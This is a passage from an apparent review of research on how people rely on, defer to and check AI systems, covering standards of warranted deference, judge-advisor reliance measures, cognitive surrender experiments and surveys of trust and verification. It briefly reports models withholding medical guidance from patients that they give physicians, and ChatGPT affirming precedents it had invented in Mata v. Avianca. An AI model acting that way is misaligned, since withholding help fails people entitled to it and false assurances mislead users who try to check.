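Karnatak and colleagues leave open whether AI systems know or believe anything. They ask what a system must provide, at the moment of use, for a person to have adequate grounds to rely on its output, check it or reject it. Accuracy is presupposed, and they add three conditions:

- *epistemic humility*: the system indicates the limits of its competence, and keeps doing so when the user presses it
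- *epistemic access*: the user can in practice inspect and challenge the basis of an answer
- *resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system does not discount what people know, or their need for guidance, because of who they appear to be

Each condition has a threshold, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. IatroBench, a test of harm from overcautious medical AI, illustrates the third condition. Five models received the same 22 clinical cases, worded once as a patient's question and once as a physician's, and they gave more complete guidance in response to the physician's wording. Ruth might therefore get a better answer than Karl by mentioning her career, although he needs it more.

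Deference is uninformed, in their terms, when a person accepts the output only because that is the easiest thing to do. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented, without verifying them. That looks like uninformed deference. When others questioned the precedents, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. If he believed it, his deference was by then arguably misinformed, because he had looked for evidence and received a misleading cue.

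Legal research tools that link their answers to sources can mislead even a lawyer who checks the links. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation of three such tools, in which the versions tested gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited a real case that did not support the claim, so a lawyer who followed the link only to confirm that the case existed would still be misinformed.

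In informed deference, the system gives reliable signals that the user can interpret. Karnatak has also studied AVA, an assistant for policy research with over 2,200 professional users. When AVA could draw on only about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users took this as a sign of a weak system. With over 4,000 World Bank reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users could recognise a refusal as a judgement about the evidence. An analyst who accepts AVA's answers because it declines when the evidence is insufficient has a good reason to defer, provided that its refusals do depend on the evidence, which users' interpretations cannot establish.

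Uninformed and misinformed deference need different remedies. A confirmation step may help someone who accepts answers out of haste, but it won't help the lawyer with the misapplied case. Karnatak and colleagues warn that it may make matters worse by sending him back to the same citation.

### Visible reasoning as a misleading cue

Many current models generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The steps can improve accuracy, and users often see them in full, in summary or as labels such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues argue that this display can lead people to defer for bad reasons. The steps read like a careful person thinking aloud, but studies have found that they don't always match the process that produced the answer.

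To defer to an AI system, a user must regard it as superior as well as humanlike. Lack and colleagues point out that other people can think too, and there are many we would not ask to calculate a dose. Machines, however, have long had a reputation for precision and objectivity. A user who sees the system as both humanlike and superior may treat a fluent list of steps as expert judgement.

The argument is conceptual. Lack and colleagues ran no experiment on chains of thought, and they state that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Their evidence comes from related cases. In one study of medical AI, some participants saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI uncritically, whereas experienced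 physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. Lack and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of searchers click through from Google's AI summaries to check the source. This is weaker evidence, since a searcher may not click because she already knew the answer, as Ruth did.

They conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This seems to conflict with the demand by Karnatak and colleagues that users be able to inspect the basis of an answer. The two positions are compatible if inspection means tracing a claim to a source outside the system rather than reading the system's own explanation. But an expert who isn't shown the system's reasons can't notice when one is bad.

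Lack and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a legitimate authority for a task if the user sufficiently understands what it does. A researcher may have it summarise articles that she has chosen if she knows that it won't verify them or notice missing ones, and she checks the summary against the originals. She doesn't need to know how it works internally. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing precisely how they work, because clinical studies show which patients they help.

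### Reliance that a person would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its AI model Claude to have, gives a different kind of test. Claude should not foster excessive reliance on itself if this isn't in the person's genuine interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own programming.

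The philosophers' tests concern a person's grounds for believing an answer, while this one concerns whether relying on the AI suits the person's own aims, so someone can pass either and fail the other. A shopkeeper who has Claude write the code for his website may endorse the arrangement even though he can't judge the code. A medical student may have excellent evidence that an AI system reads scans better than she does, which would satisfy Lange, yet regret deferring to it because she is supposed to be learning to read them. Endorsement also depends on what people know when they reflect. Karl might approve of his reliance tonight but change his mind after hearing that the assistant often gets drug interactions wrong.

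The test sets an aim that Claude may not always meet. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this about the constitution as a whole. So did Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, at a panel covered in the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

### Applying the standards to the four people

Each standard can be applied to the four people with the tablets, but each requires different facts about them.

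| Standard | Ruth | Daniel | Ines | Karl | Facts needed about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Keeps her own view unless the assistant outperforms her | May defer only if he has reason to see the assistant as an authority | Reasonable | Unreasonable | Accuracy without the assistant; evidence about the assistant |
| Total evidence, with Lange's four conditions | Weighs the answer with what she knows | Would have had to reconsider if the leaflet had disagreed | Reasonable if the assistant qualifies and no condition holds | Unreasonable | Own reasons; other sources consulted; evidence about the assistant |
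| Warranted reliance | Not deferring | Not deferring | Informed, if the assistant's signals support her | Uninformed | What the user saw and could inspect; why they accepted it |
| Understanding of the tool | Can judge the answer without it | Has the leaflet to go by | Reasonable if she knows the assistant's limits | Unreasonable | Knowledge of what the assistant can and can't do |
| Endorsement on reflection | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Might pass for one night | Present wishes and long-term aims |

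Preemption has the odd consequence that Ruth, a retired nurse, should set her training aside even when she remembers something relevant, provided the assistant is more accurate than she is and she has reason to think so. On Lange's view, she could still use her training.

Ines is a harder case than she first appears because these accounts may disagree about her. She may have gathered her evidence about the assistant over months or read it in an independent evaluation. Either is enough for Hardwig, and for Lange if the assistant meets his requirements. Karnatak and colleagues consider what the system provides at the moment of use. If the assistant answered only "yes", without a source or any indication of its limits, they might not count her reliance as warranted. It seems wrong to fault her for this, since the omission is a defect in the assistant and she had already made up for it by gathering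 evidence.

Karl fails every test that requires grounds for deferring, but small changes to the story would change the classification. If a neat list of reasoning steps had persuaded him, his deference would be misinformed rather than uninformed. If he had asked because he was too tired to open the leaflet in his hand, his deference would still be uninformed, but he would not depend on the assistant.

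The assistant cannot see most of the facts in the last column. Askell and colleagues note that Claude typically can't verify what users say about themselves, and they suggest imagining a thousand different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. The thousand people asking about the two medicines would include people like Ruth, Daniel, Ines and Karl. If the assistant said "yes" and also directed them to the leaflet's section on interactions, Ruth would lose a few seconds and Karl could do what Daniel did.

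## How is reliance on AI measured when the right answer is known?

An experimenter, unlike the assistant, can find out what Ruth, Daniel, Ines and Karl would each have answered without the assistant's help. Most researchers do this with the judge-advisor design, which psychologists first used to study how people take advice from one another. The person is the "judge", who makes the decision, and the AI system is the "advisor". According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, studies of this kind with an AI advisor surged around 2020.

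### Two answers and a piece of advice

The design has four steps:

1. The participant studies a case and gives an initial answer.
2. The participant sees the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as the initial one.
4. The researcher compares all three answers with the answer key.

Suppose Omar, a trainee at an insurance company, has to decide whether a policy covers each of 100 claims. His initial answer and the AI's are both right on 50 claims and both wrong on 8. On 30 claims only the AI is right, and Omar switches to its answer on 24 of them. On the other 12 only Omar is right, but he switches to the AI's answer on 9 of them and keeps his own on 3. He always keeps his answer when the AI agrees with him.

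Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found three schemes for labelling them. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, ten used the traditional scheme, ten the appropriateness scheme (which dates from 2023), and two the dominance scheme.

| Initial answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Omar's claims |
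|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial underreliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 24 |
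| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | No label | Detrimental underreliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

The traditional scheme ignores the initial answer, so it counts 17 cases of overreliance for Omar, including the 8 claims he had already got wrong before he saw any advice. The appropriateness scheme counts only the 9 claims on which he switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It has no label for cases where he and the AI were initially both right or both wrong, because in a yes-or-no task this means they already agreed, and we can't tell whether the advice influenced him. The dominance scheme labels all eight outcomes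 by whether the AI's influence did good or harm. Oddly, it describes someone who corrects a mistake on good advice as showing "beneficial overreliance".

An initial answer may also be a guess. If an experimenter made Karl answer the question about the two medicines before he saw the advice, he would have to guess and might say "yes". The assistant would then agree with him, and the experimenter would record no sign of reliance, even though Karl is the most dependent of the four people. Eight of the 22 experiments asked participants how confident they were, which would help to identify such guesses.

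### The formulas

Researchers combine these outcomes into a few measures. Schemmer and colleagues defined two of them, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

| Measure | Formula | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers | 91/100 = 91% |
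| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the initial answer differed from the AI's | 33/42 = 79% |
| RAIR | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the initial answer was wrong and the advice right | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| RSR | Right initial answers kept ÷ cases where the initial answer was right and the advice wrong | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all final answers | 77/100 = 77% |

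Omar's agreement fraction suggests that he relies on the AI for nearly everything, but on 58 of those 91 claims he had given the same answer before he saw the advice. The switch fraction leaves these out. (Some researchers divide the switches by all decisions instead, which would give Omar 33%.) Neither measure uses the answer key, so neither shows whether he was right to agree or switch.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of how far they could have moved:

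weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If a loss adjuster first values a damaged roof at £4,000, sees an AI estimate of £6,000 and settles on £5,500, the weight she gives the advice is 1,500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. If her first estimate had equalled the AI's, the weight would be undefined. The weight doesn't measure whether she was right to change her estimate. If the repair costs £5,800, the advice helped her, but if it costs £4,100, her first estimate was closer.

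RAIR and RSR do use the answer key, but they have to be read together, because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Omar's RAIR is 0.80, but he also switched on 9 of the 12 claims where the AI was wrong (75%), so he was almost as likely to follow bad advice as good. If a person switches at random with a fixed probability, their RAIR and RSR will add up to 1 on average, and Omar's add up to 1.05. If he had chosen at random which 33 of the 42 disagreements to switch on, he could have expected to get about 76 claims right, one fewer than he did.

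On his own, Omar would have got 62 claims right, so the AI helped him a great deal. But he would have got 80 right if he had accepted its answer every time. By resisting its advice, he got 3 claims right that the AI got wrong, but got 6 wrong that it got right. With the same RAIR, he would have had to keep his own answer on 6 of the 12 claims where only he was right to match the AI's score. As in the track-record argument for preemption, overruling a more accurate advisor improves accuracy only for someone who is good at spotting its mistakes.

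The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes one definition of appropriate reliance, under which a pair of RAIR and RSR values is appropriate only if the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Omar fails this test. That doesn't mean his employer should tell him to accept all the AI's advice. Final accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though wrongly refusing to pay for a burnt-down house is worse than wrongly paying for a bicycle. A trainee who never looks at the claims also won't notice if the AI gets worse.

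### Why one number can mislead

Measures that don't separate people switching more often from people switching when they should can make a remedy, such as adding explanations, look more useful than it is. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, ranging from 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase in RAIR and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease in RSR. We would expect this pattern if the examples simply made people more willing to switch, yet RAIR alone would make the examples look like a success.

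*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with a combined score. Adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made people follow advice more often, and this effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, following more of it raises a combined score even if people are no better at recognising mistakes.

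Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 underreliance. The studies' designs also limit what they show. Twenty used laypeople or paid online workers, which about half of the papers acknowledge as a limitation, and seven used a simulated AI. Little of this evidence concerns people like Omar, who are learning a job and will have to answer for their decisions.

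### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Omar would have scored higher by following the AI every time, which suggests he relied on it too little. But he ended up wrong on 15 claims that either he or the AI had been right about, and 9 of those errors came from accepting bad advice, which suggests he relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the same contradiction appears in published experiments. They resolve it by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it.

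They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. For Omar this is 33/42, the same as his switch fraction. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how likely each is to be right in cases of that kind. This decision-maker may only choose between the two answers. Four scores follow:

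- The *baseline* is the better of always following the person and always following the AI. For Omar's claims this is 80.
- The *benchmark* is what the rational decision-maker could expect by choosing case by case. Here it is at most 92, because on 8 claims both answers are wrong.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. With 33 switches, Omar could at best have taken all 30 pieces of good advice and 3 bad ones, for a score of 89.
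- The *behavioural performance* is what the person actually scored, which was 77.

The gap between baseline and benchmark, 12 claims, is the most that combining Omar's judgments with the AI's could add. Guo and colleagues measure losses as fractions of this gap. Reliance loss is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. Omar's is (92 − 89) ÷ 12, or 0.25. Discrimination loss is what a person loses by following the AI in the wrong cases. Omar's is (89 − 77) ÷ 12, or 1.00. His losses add up to more than 1 because he finished below the baseline. By this account, he followed the AI slightly too often, in 79% of disagreements when 71% would have been best, but four fifths of his loss came from following it in the wrong cases.

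The benchmark of 92 is valid only if something in the claims could have shown which answer to choose. If nothing could, the rational decision-maker would follow the AI every time and score 80. The best reliance level would then be 100%, and the same behaviour from Omar would count as relying on the AI too little. The baseline and benchmark would also be equal, so his losses could not be expressed as a share of the difference between them.

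Experimenters seldom know how much a decision-maker could have learned from the cases, especially when each case is a different text. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they let the rational decision-maker choose with hindsight, as in Omar's 92. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. They mainly report results based on the upper limit, after checking that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

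This approach removes much of the conflict between experimenters and Hardwig over Ines. Guo and colleagues judge her policy by its expected results, even if the assistant is occasionally wrong. If nothing in the question or the answer could reveal a mistake, following a reliable assistant every time is the right policy. However, they compare her with a rational decision-maker who makes perfect use of every detail of the case. If a pharmacist could have spotted the mistake, the measure would still count a discrimination loss against Ines, even though she could not have avoided it.

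### Old experiments, new conclusions

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to data from three earlier experiments and in each case added to or changed the original interpretation.

In a 2019 experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants did better and accepted the AI's answer more often when it gave them more information. Lai and Tan called the rate of acceptance "trust", though by Lee and See's distinction it is reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that the AI alone outscored the participants in every condition, and that even the rational decision-maker could hardly improve on it. The task was therefore poorly suited to studying what people can add to an AI's judgement. They also found that telling participants how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words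 that had influenced it, while the reliance loss was about the same.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) used questions from an American law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. With its help, people did better than either they or the AI would have done alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance, because people did better with them when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was best, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. Warning them to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, but teaching them to recognise the questions it tends to get wrong might have helped a lot.

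The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), tested the judge-advisor design itself. Participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, and others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The experimenters found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who had answered first came closer to the right level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

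Asking people for an initial answer before showing them the AI's advice may change the reliance that researchers want to measure. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) mentions earlier work in which making people decide first was one of three techniques for reducing overreliance. Most experiments on appropriate reliance use this technique, so they may underestimate how much people rely on a chatbot, which usually gives its answer before the user has settled on one.

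Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't suit every decision, because it allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. A loss adjuster, for example, can settle on a third figure. They also note that discrimination loss has two possible causes, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself. In an experiment by He and colleagues on the second cause, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately. Those who had underestimated themselves did worse after the tutorial. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done may have made these participants feel superior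 to the AI.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied reliance in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, and use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting its output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberation.

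All three experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

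Participants who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

When the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants consulted it on only 52.8% of trials. They followed its answer on 79.8% of the trials where they consulted it, or about 42% of all trials where it was set to be wrong. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI opened the chat more often, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking opened it less often. The 79.8% therefore describes a group that was probably more inclined to follow the chatbot than the participants as a whole. It is still the better measure of how people respond to a wrong answer they have seen, while the 42%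 is a better guide to how often people will follow a faulty chatbot when they are free to ignore it.

A more serious problem is that participants answered each puzzle only once. Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, and without an initial answer we can't tell who changed their mind. The group that worked alone allows a rough estimate. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, having it available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all trials. If it had no effect when people didn't open it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the trials when they did. That is still a large drop, but 79.8% of the answers on those trials matched the chatbot's wrong answer, so roughly two thirds of these mistakes would probably have happened without it.

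In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. People under time pressure followed 67.4% of the right answers they saw and 72.3% of the wrong ones.

In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned money for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Unlike the explanations in the earlier studies, the rewards and feedback improved people's choices about when to follow the AI. Part of the gain probably came from people working harder on the puzzles themselves, because accuracy on the one puzzle without a chatbot was 64.2%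 with rewards and feedback and 42.4% without.

Across all the experiments, Shaw and Nave classified the trials on which participants had consulted a chatbot that was wrong. They counted 73.2% as "cognitive surrender" because the participant followed the wrong answer, and 19.7% as "cognitive offloading" because the participant rejected it and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, the participant rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave define surrender as an absence of critical thought, but a participant's answer alone can't show whether they thought critically. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as surrendering, while one who copied a right answer without reading the explanation would be left out, because the count includes only trials where the chatbot was wrong.

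Shaw and Nave also point to self-rated confidence, which averaged 77.0% among participants with access to the chatbot and 65.3% among those without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The higher confidence could reflect uncritical acceptance, but it could also reflect a reasonable belief that chatbots are good at short arithmetic puzzles. The hidden instructions made this one fail far more often than most users had reason to expect. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, and that deferring to a system with better statistical performance may be best.

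### What everyday use lacks

To make their experiments more like ordinary chatbot use, Shaw and Nave did without the initial answer. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no answer key either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explains why the usual measures fail in these conditions. People work with a chatbot through repeated questions and revisions, so there is often no single moment of decision. They may accept part of a reply and reject the rest. Many of their questions, such as those about careers or relationships, have no agreed right answer.

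Nora's argument with the AI about grain prices has all three problems. She had no settled view at the start, she took some of the AI's points and dropped others, and historians may never agree on why prices fell that year. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for this argument. Neither can the weight of advice, because it requires two numerical estimates from her and one from the AI.

The paper on overreliance suggests some substitutes for a recorded initial answer. For writing, researchers could measure how much of the AI's text survives in the final version, or how far the user's own draft changed. But the second measure requires a draft written before the user sees the AI's, and many people now ask for the AI's draft first. For advice, researchers could ask later whether users achieved what they wanted. Relying on the AI would count as overreliance if the user didn't achieve it, and not relying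 on it would count as underreliance if the user could have succeeded only with the AI's help. The first rule can count reasonable reliance as overreliance, since good advice sometimes ends badly. The second requires knowing what would have happened with the AI's help, which is as hard to observe as an initial answer that nobody recorded.

Omar's employer would probably record each of his final decisions beside the AI's recommendation. It could calculate only his agreement fraction, 91%, from these records alone. It would get the same figure for a colleague who decided every claim before looking at the recommendation, never changed an answer, and happened to agree with the AI 91 times.

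## Do people who trust an AI system check it less?

Omar's employer might try to tell him apart from his colleague by also recording whether each of them opens the policy document before accepting the AI's recommendation. If people who trust an AI system check it less, that record would also show who trusts it. Recent studies disagree about whether chatbot users who trust the system check it less.

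### The assumption from automation research

Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Operators generally used the controller when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant, and took over when they trusted it less. The same amount of trust can therefore lead to opposite behaviour. An experienced operator may trust the controller and still work by hand, while a beginner who doubts it may leave it on.

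That finding is about who does the work, and someone can hand over a task and still check the result. According to Pyae, Lee and See's framework implicitly assumes that people check a system less the more they trust it, and later researchers adopted this assumption. Designers who accept it expect that users will need to check a chatbot less if it earns the right amount of trust.

Pyae gives two reasons why the link between trust and less checking might not hold for chatbots. First, an operator or a doctor usually accepts or overrides a single recommendation, whereas a chatbot user rewords questions and combines parts of several replies, and so has many chances to check. Second, a chatbot user can look up a fact in a few seconds, whereas in many of the older settings nobody could test the system's advice before having to act on it.

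Another reason to expect a weak relationship between trust and checking is that the value of a check depends not only on the chance that the answer is wrong, but also on the chance that the check would reveal this and the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot about a tax rule, where a mistake would cost £2,000 and looking the rule up would catch 80% of mistakes. If she thinks the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the check is worth £160. If she trusts it far more and thinks it is wrong only 1% of the time, the check is still worth £16. Checking takes £2 worth of her time, so she checks either way. If she asks for a café's opening hours, where a mistake would cost her £5, and checking would also take £2 worth of her time, she won't check even if she expects the chatbot to be wrong 40% of the time. Her trust affects whether she checks only in cases between these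 two. Trust could therefore reduce checking, other things being equal, and still be a poor predictor of who checks.

### Pyae's survey

Pyae tested whether people who trust a chatbot check it less, using the 153 chatbot users in his survey, about nine in ten of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. He compared how strongly they agreed with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and how strongly they agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Trust and checking had almost no linear relationship in this sample, with a correlation of .01 (95% interval −.15 to .17).

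Five respondents had given the same answer to all ten rating questions, probably without reading them. When Pyae removed them, the correlation moved to −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. Five people can shift the result this far because someone who answers "strongly agree" to everything appears both to trust the system greatly and to check everything. The correlation without them is therefore probably the better estimate. It is still compatible with no relationship, and if it is exactly right, trust accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in checking.

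Pyae claims only that there is no moderate or strong inverse relationship, but even that is slightly too strong, because the interval reaches −.28, which is close to what many researchers would call moderate. He also measured trust and checking with one question each, and the noise in single-question measures pulls correlations towards zero. If only 60% of the variation in the answers to each question reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −.20 would show up as −.12, and one of −.47 as −.28.

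These self-reports may also overstate checking, because people like to say that they check. Pyae recruited his respondents through technology-oriented online communities, and three quarters came from computing or engineering, where people are trained to test their work. He reports the same pattern among beginners and people from other fields, but these groups were small. Respondents asked whether they "generally" trust a chatbot also have to average over everything they use it for. The bookkeeper might honestly say that she generally trusts hers while thinking of the times she asks it about cafés.

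Some of the written answers suggest that trust and checking can go together. One respondent usually trusts the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but always checks the response. Pyae compares this kind of checking to proofreading, which careful editors do even for writers they admire.

He also divides users' oversight of chatbots into two kinds. *Evaluative* oversight is checking whether an answer is acceptable, without changing it. *Interventionist* oversight shapes what the chatbot produces, and includes asking for a better version, correcting the chatbot and insisting on approving its actions. The three interventionist habits had small positive correlations with trust (.19 to .23), and correlated more strongly with satisfaction (.38 to .48) than checking did (.21).

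The division makes sense, but the evidence that trust goes with intervening is weak. The correlations with trust fell to between .12 and .14, and were no longer statistically significant, when Pyae used a method that compares only the rank order of answers. The careless respondents would also have inflated the correlations. The questions also differ in kind, since the one about checking covers what people do, the one about correction covers whether they feel comfortable telling the chatbot that it is wrong, and the one about approval covers what they prefer.

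### Recorded checking

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did instead of asking them about it. They gave 199 adults six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Three of these answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button to open a web search, or consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

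Most participants checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two opened at least one page outside AI tools for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Participants were about as likely to open such a page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, so they were not singling out the answers that needed checking.

Participants with more trust in chatbots opened far fewer of these pages. In the statistical model, raising a given person's trust by one standard deviation cut their odds of opening one to about a fifteenth. That figure exaggerates the difference between groups, because most participants had such fixed habits that even a large change in odds would not alter what they did. A standard approximation that averages over such people gives a smaller effect, with the odds falling to a little under half their original value. A group that checked 55% of answers would then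 check about 35%. That difference is still substantial and hard to reconcile with Pyae's near-zero correlation.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Participants with more trust were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, and less likely to consult ordinary websites or other AI tools. Pyae's question about double-checking doesn't rule out asking the chatbot itself. If trusting users go back to the chatbot and distrustful users go elsewhere, both can truthfully say that they double-check. Trust would then affect where people check more than whether they check. Neither team tested this. Other differences between the studies could also matter, including the age of the participants, who averaged 46 in Yazan's study.

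Another problem is that Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something participants brought with them, but measured it after the six questions. By then everyone had received three wrong answers, and those who had looked things up were the most likely to have noticed. Low trust may have made them check, or checking may have lowered their trust. Some of the trust was probably there beforehand, because people who often used chatbots reported more of it, but the study can't show how much.

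*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that trust reduces checking. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of what people see at the same time and estimates the effect of each separately. People were less likely to verify an AI-generated search result when its sources were highly credible. However, they may have trusted the sources rather than the AI system, as when someone accepts a summary because it cites a health ministry. Participants also checked more when they were sceptical about the information, but prompts to verify did not make them check more.

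A check doesn't show that the user ended up better informed, either. Yazan and colleagues found that opening more ordinary web pages was not associated with more correct answers, but consulting another AI tool was. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and chat, found no evidence that more extensive checking made a correct answer more likely.

### Why students use what they distrust

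The eight students Pal and colleagues interviewed trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more, and they gave different reasons for the trust and for the use. They based their trust on how competent they judged each to be. They thought teaching assistants knew where people get stuck, and they expected AI to invent things and reason shallowly.

How often they turned to each source depended instead on availability and the risk of embarrassment. They could ask AI at any hour without anyone knowing, whereas a question to a teaching assistant might look foolish or be a nuisance. One student who knew that AI makes mistakes said that "I can check it privately without anyone judging me", and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

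If trust and reliance operate independently, as Pal and colleagues suggest, making an AI more accurate may change what students think of it without changing how much they use it. Lee and Moray's finding suggests a less drastic explanation. A student stuck on a problem at two in the morning, with no teaching assistant available, has very little confidence in solving it alone, and even a small amount of trust in the AI can exceed that confidence. This doesn't explain why students use the AI during the day, when they could ask a teaching assistant. Embarrassment has to account for that, if a student would rather ask a poor source than be embarrassed in front of a good one. Lee and Moray's operators did not have to consider embarrassment because they dealt only with a machine.

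The interviews suggest that frequent use of AI isn't necessarily a sign of trust, and for the same reason, how much people check its answers may not show how much they trust it. A student who distrusts AI but uses it all day may check its answers often, or may be too tired to check them.

### Does checking change trust?

If checking can lower trust, as it may have done in Yazan's study, an experiment has to control who checks. Liao and Sundar came close to this in *Chat but Verify* (2026). They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

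Liao and Sundar varied the assistant's manner and the means of checking its answers. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, the conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. Some participants had no means of checking, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could press a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and some had to press such a button before they could go on.

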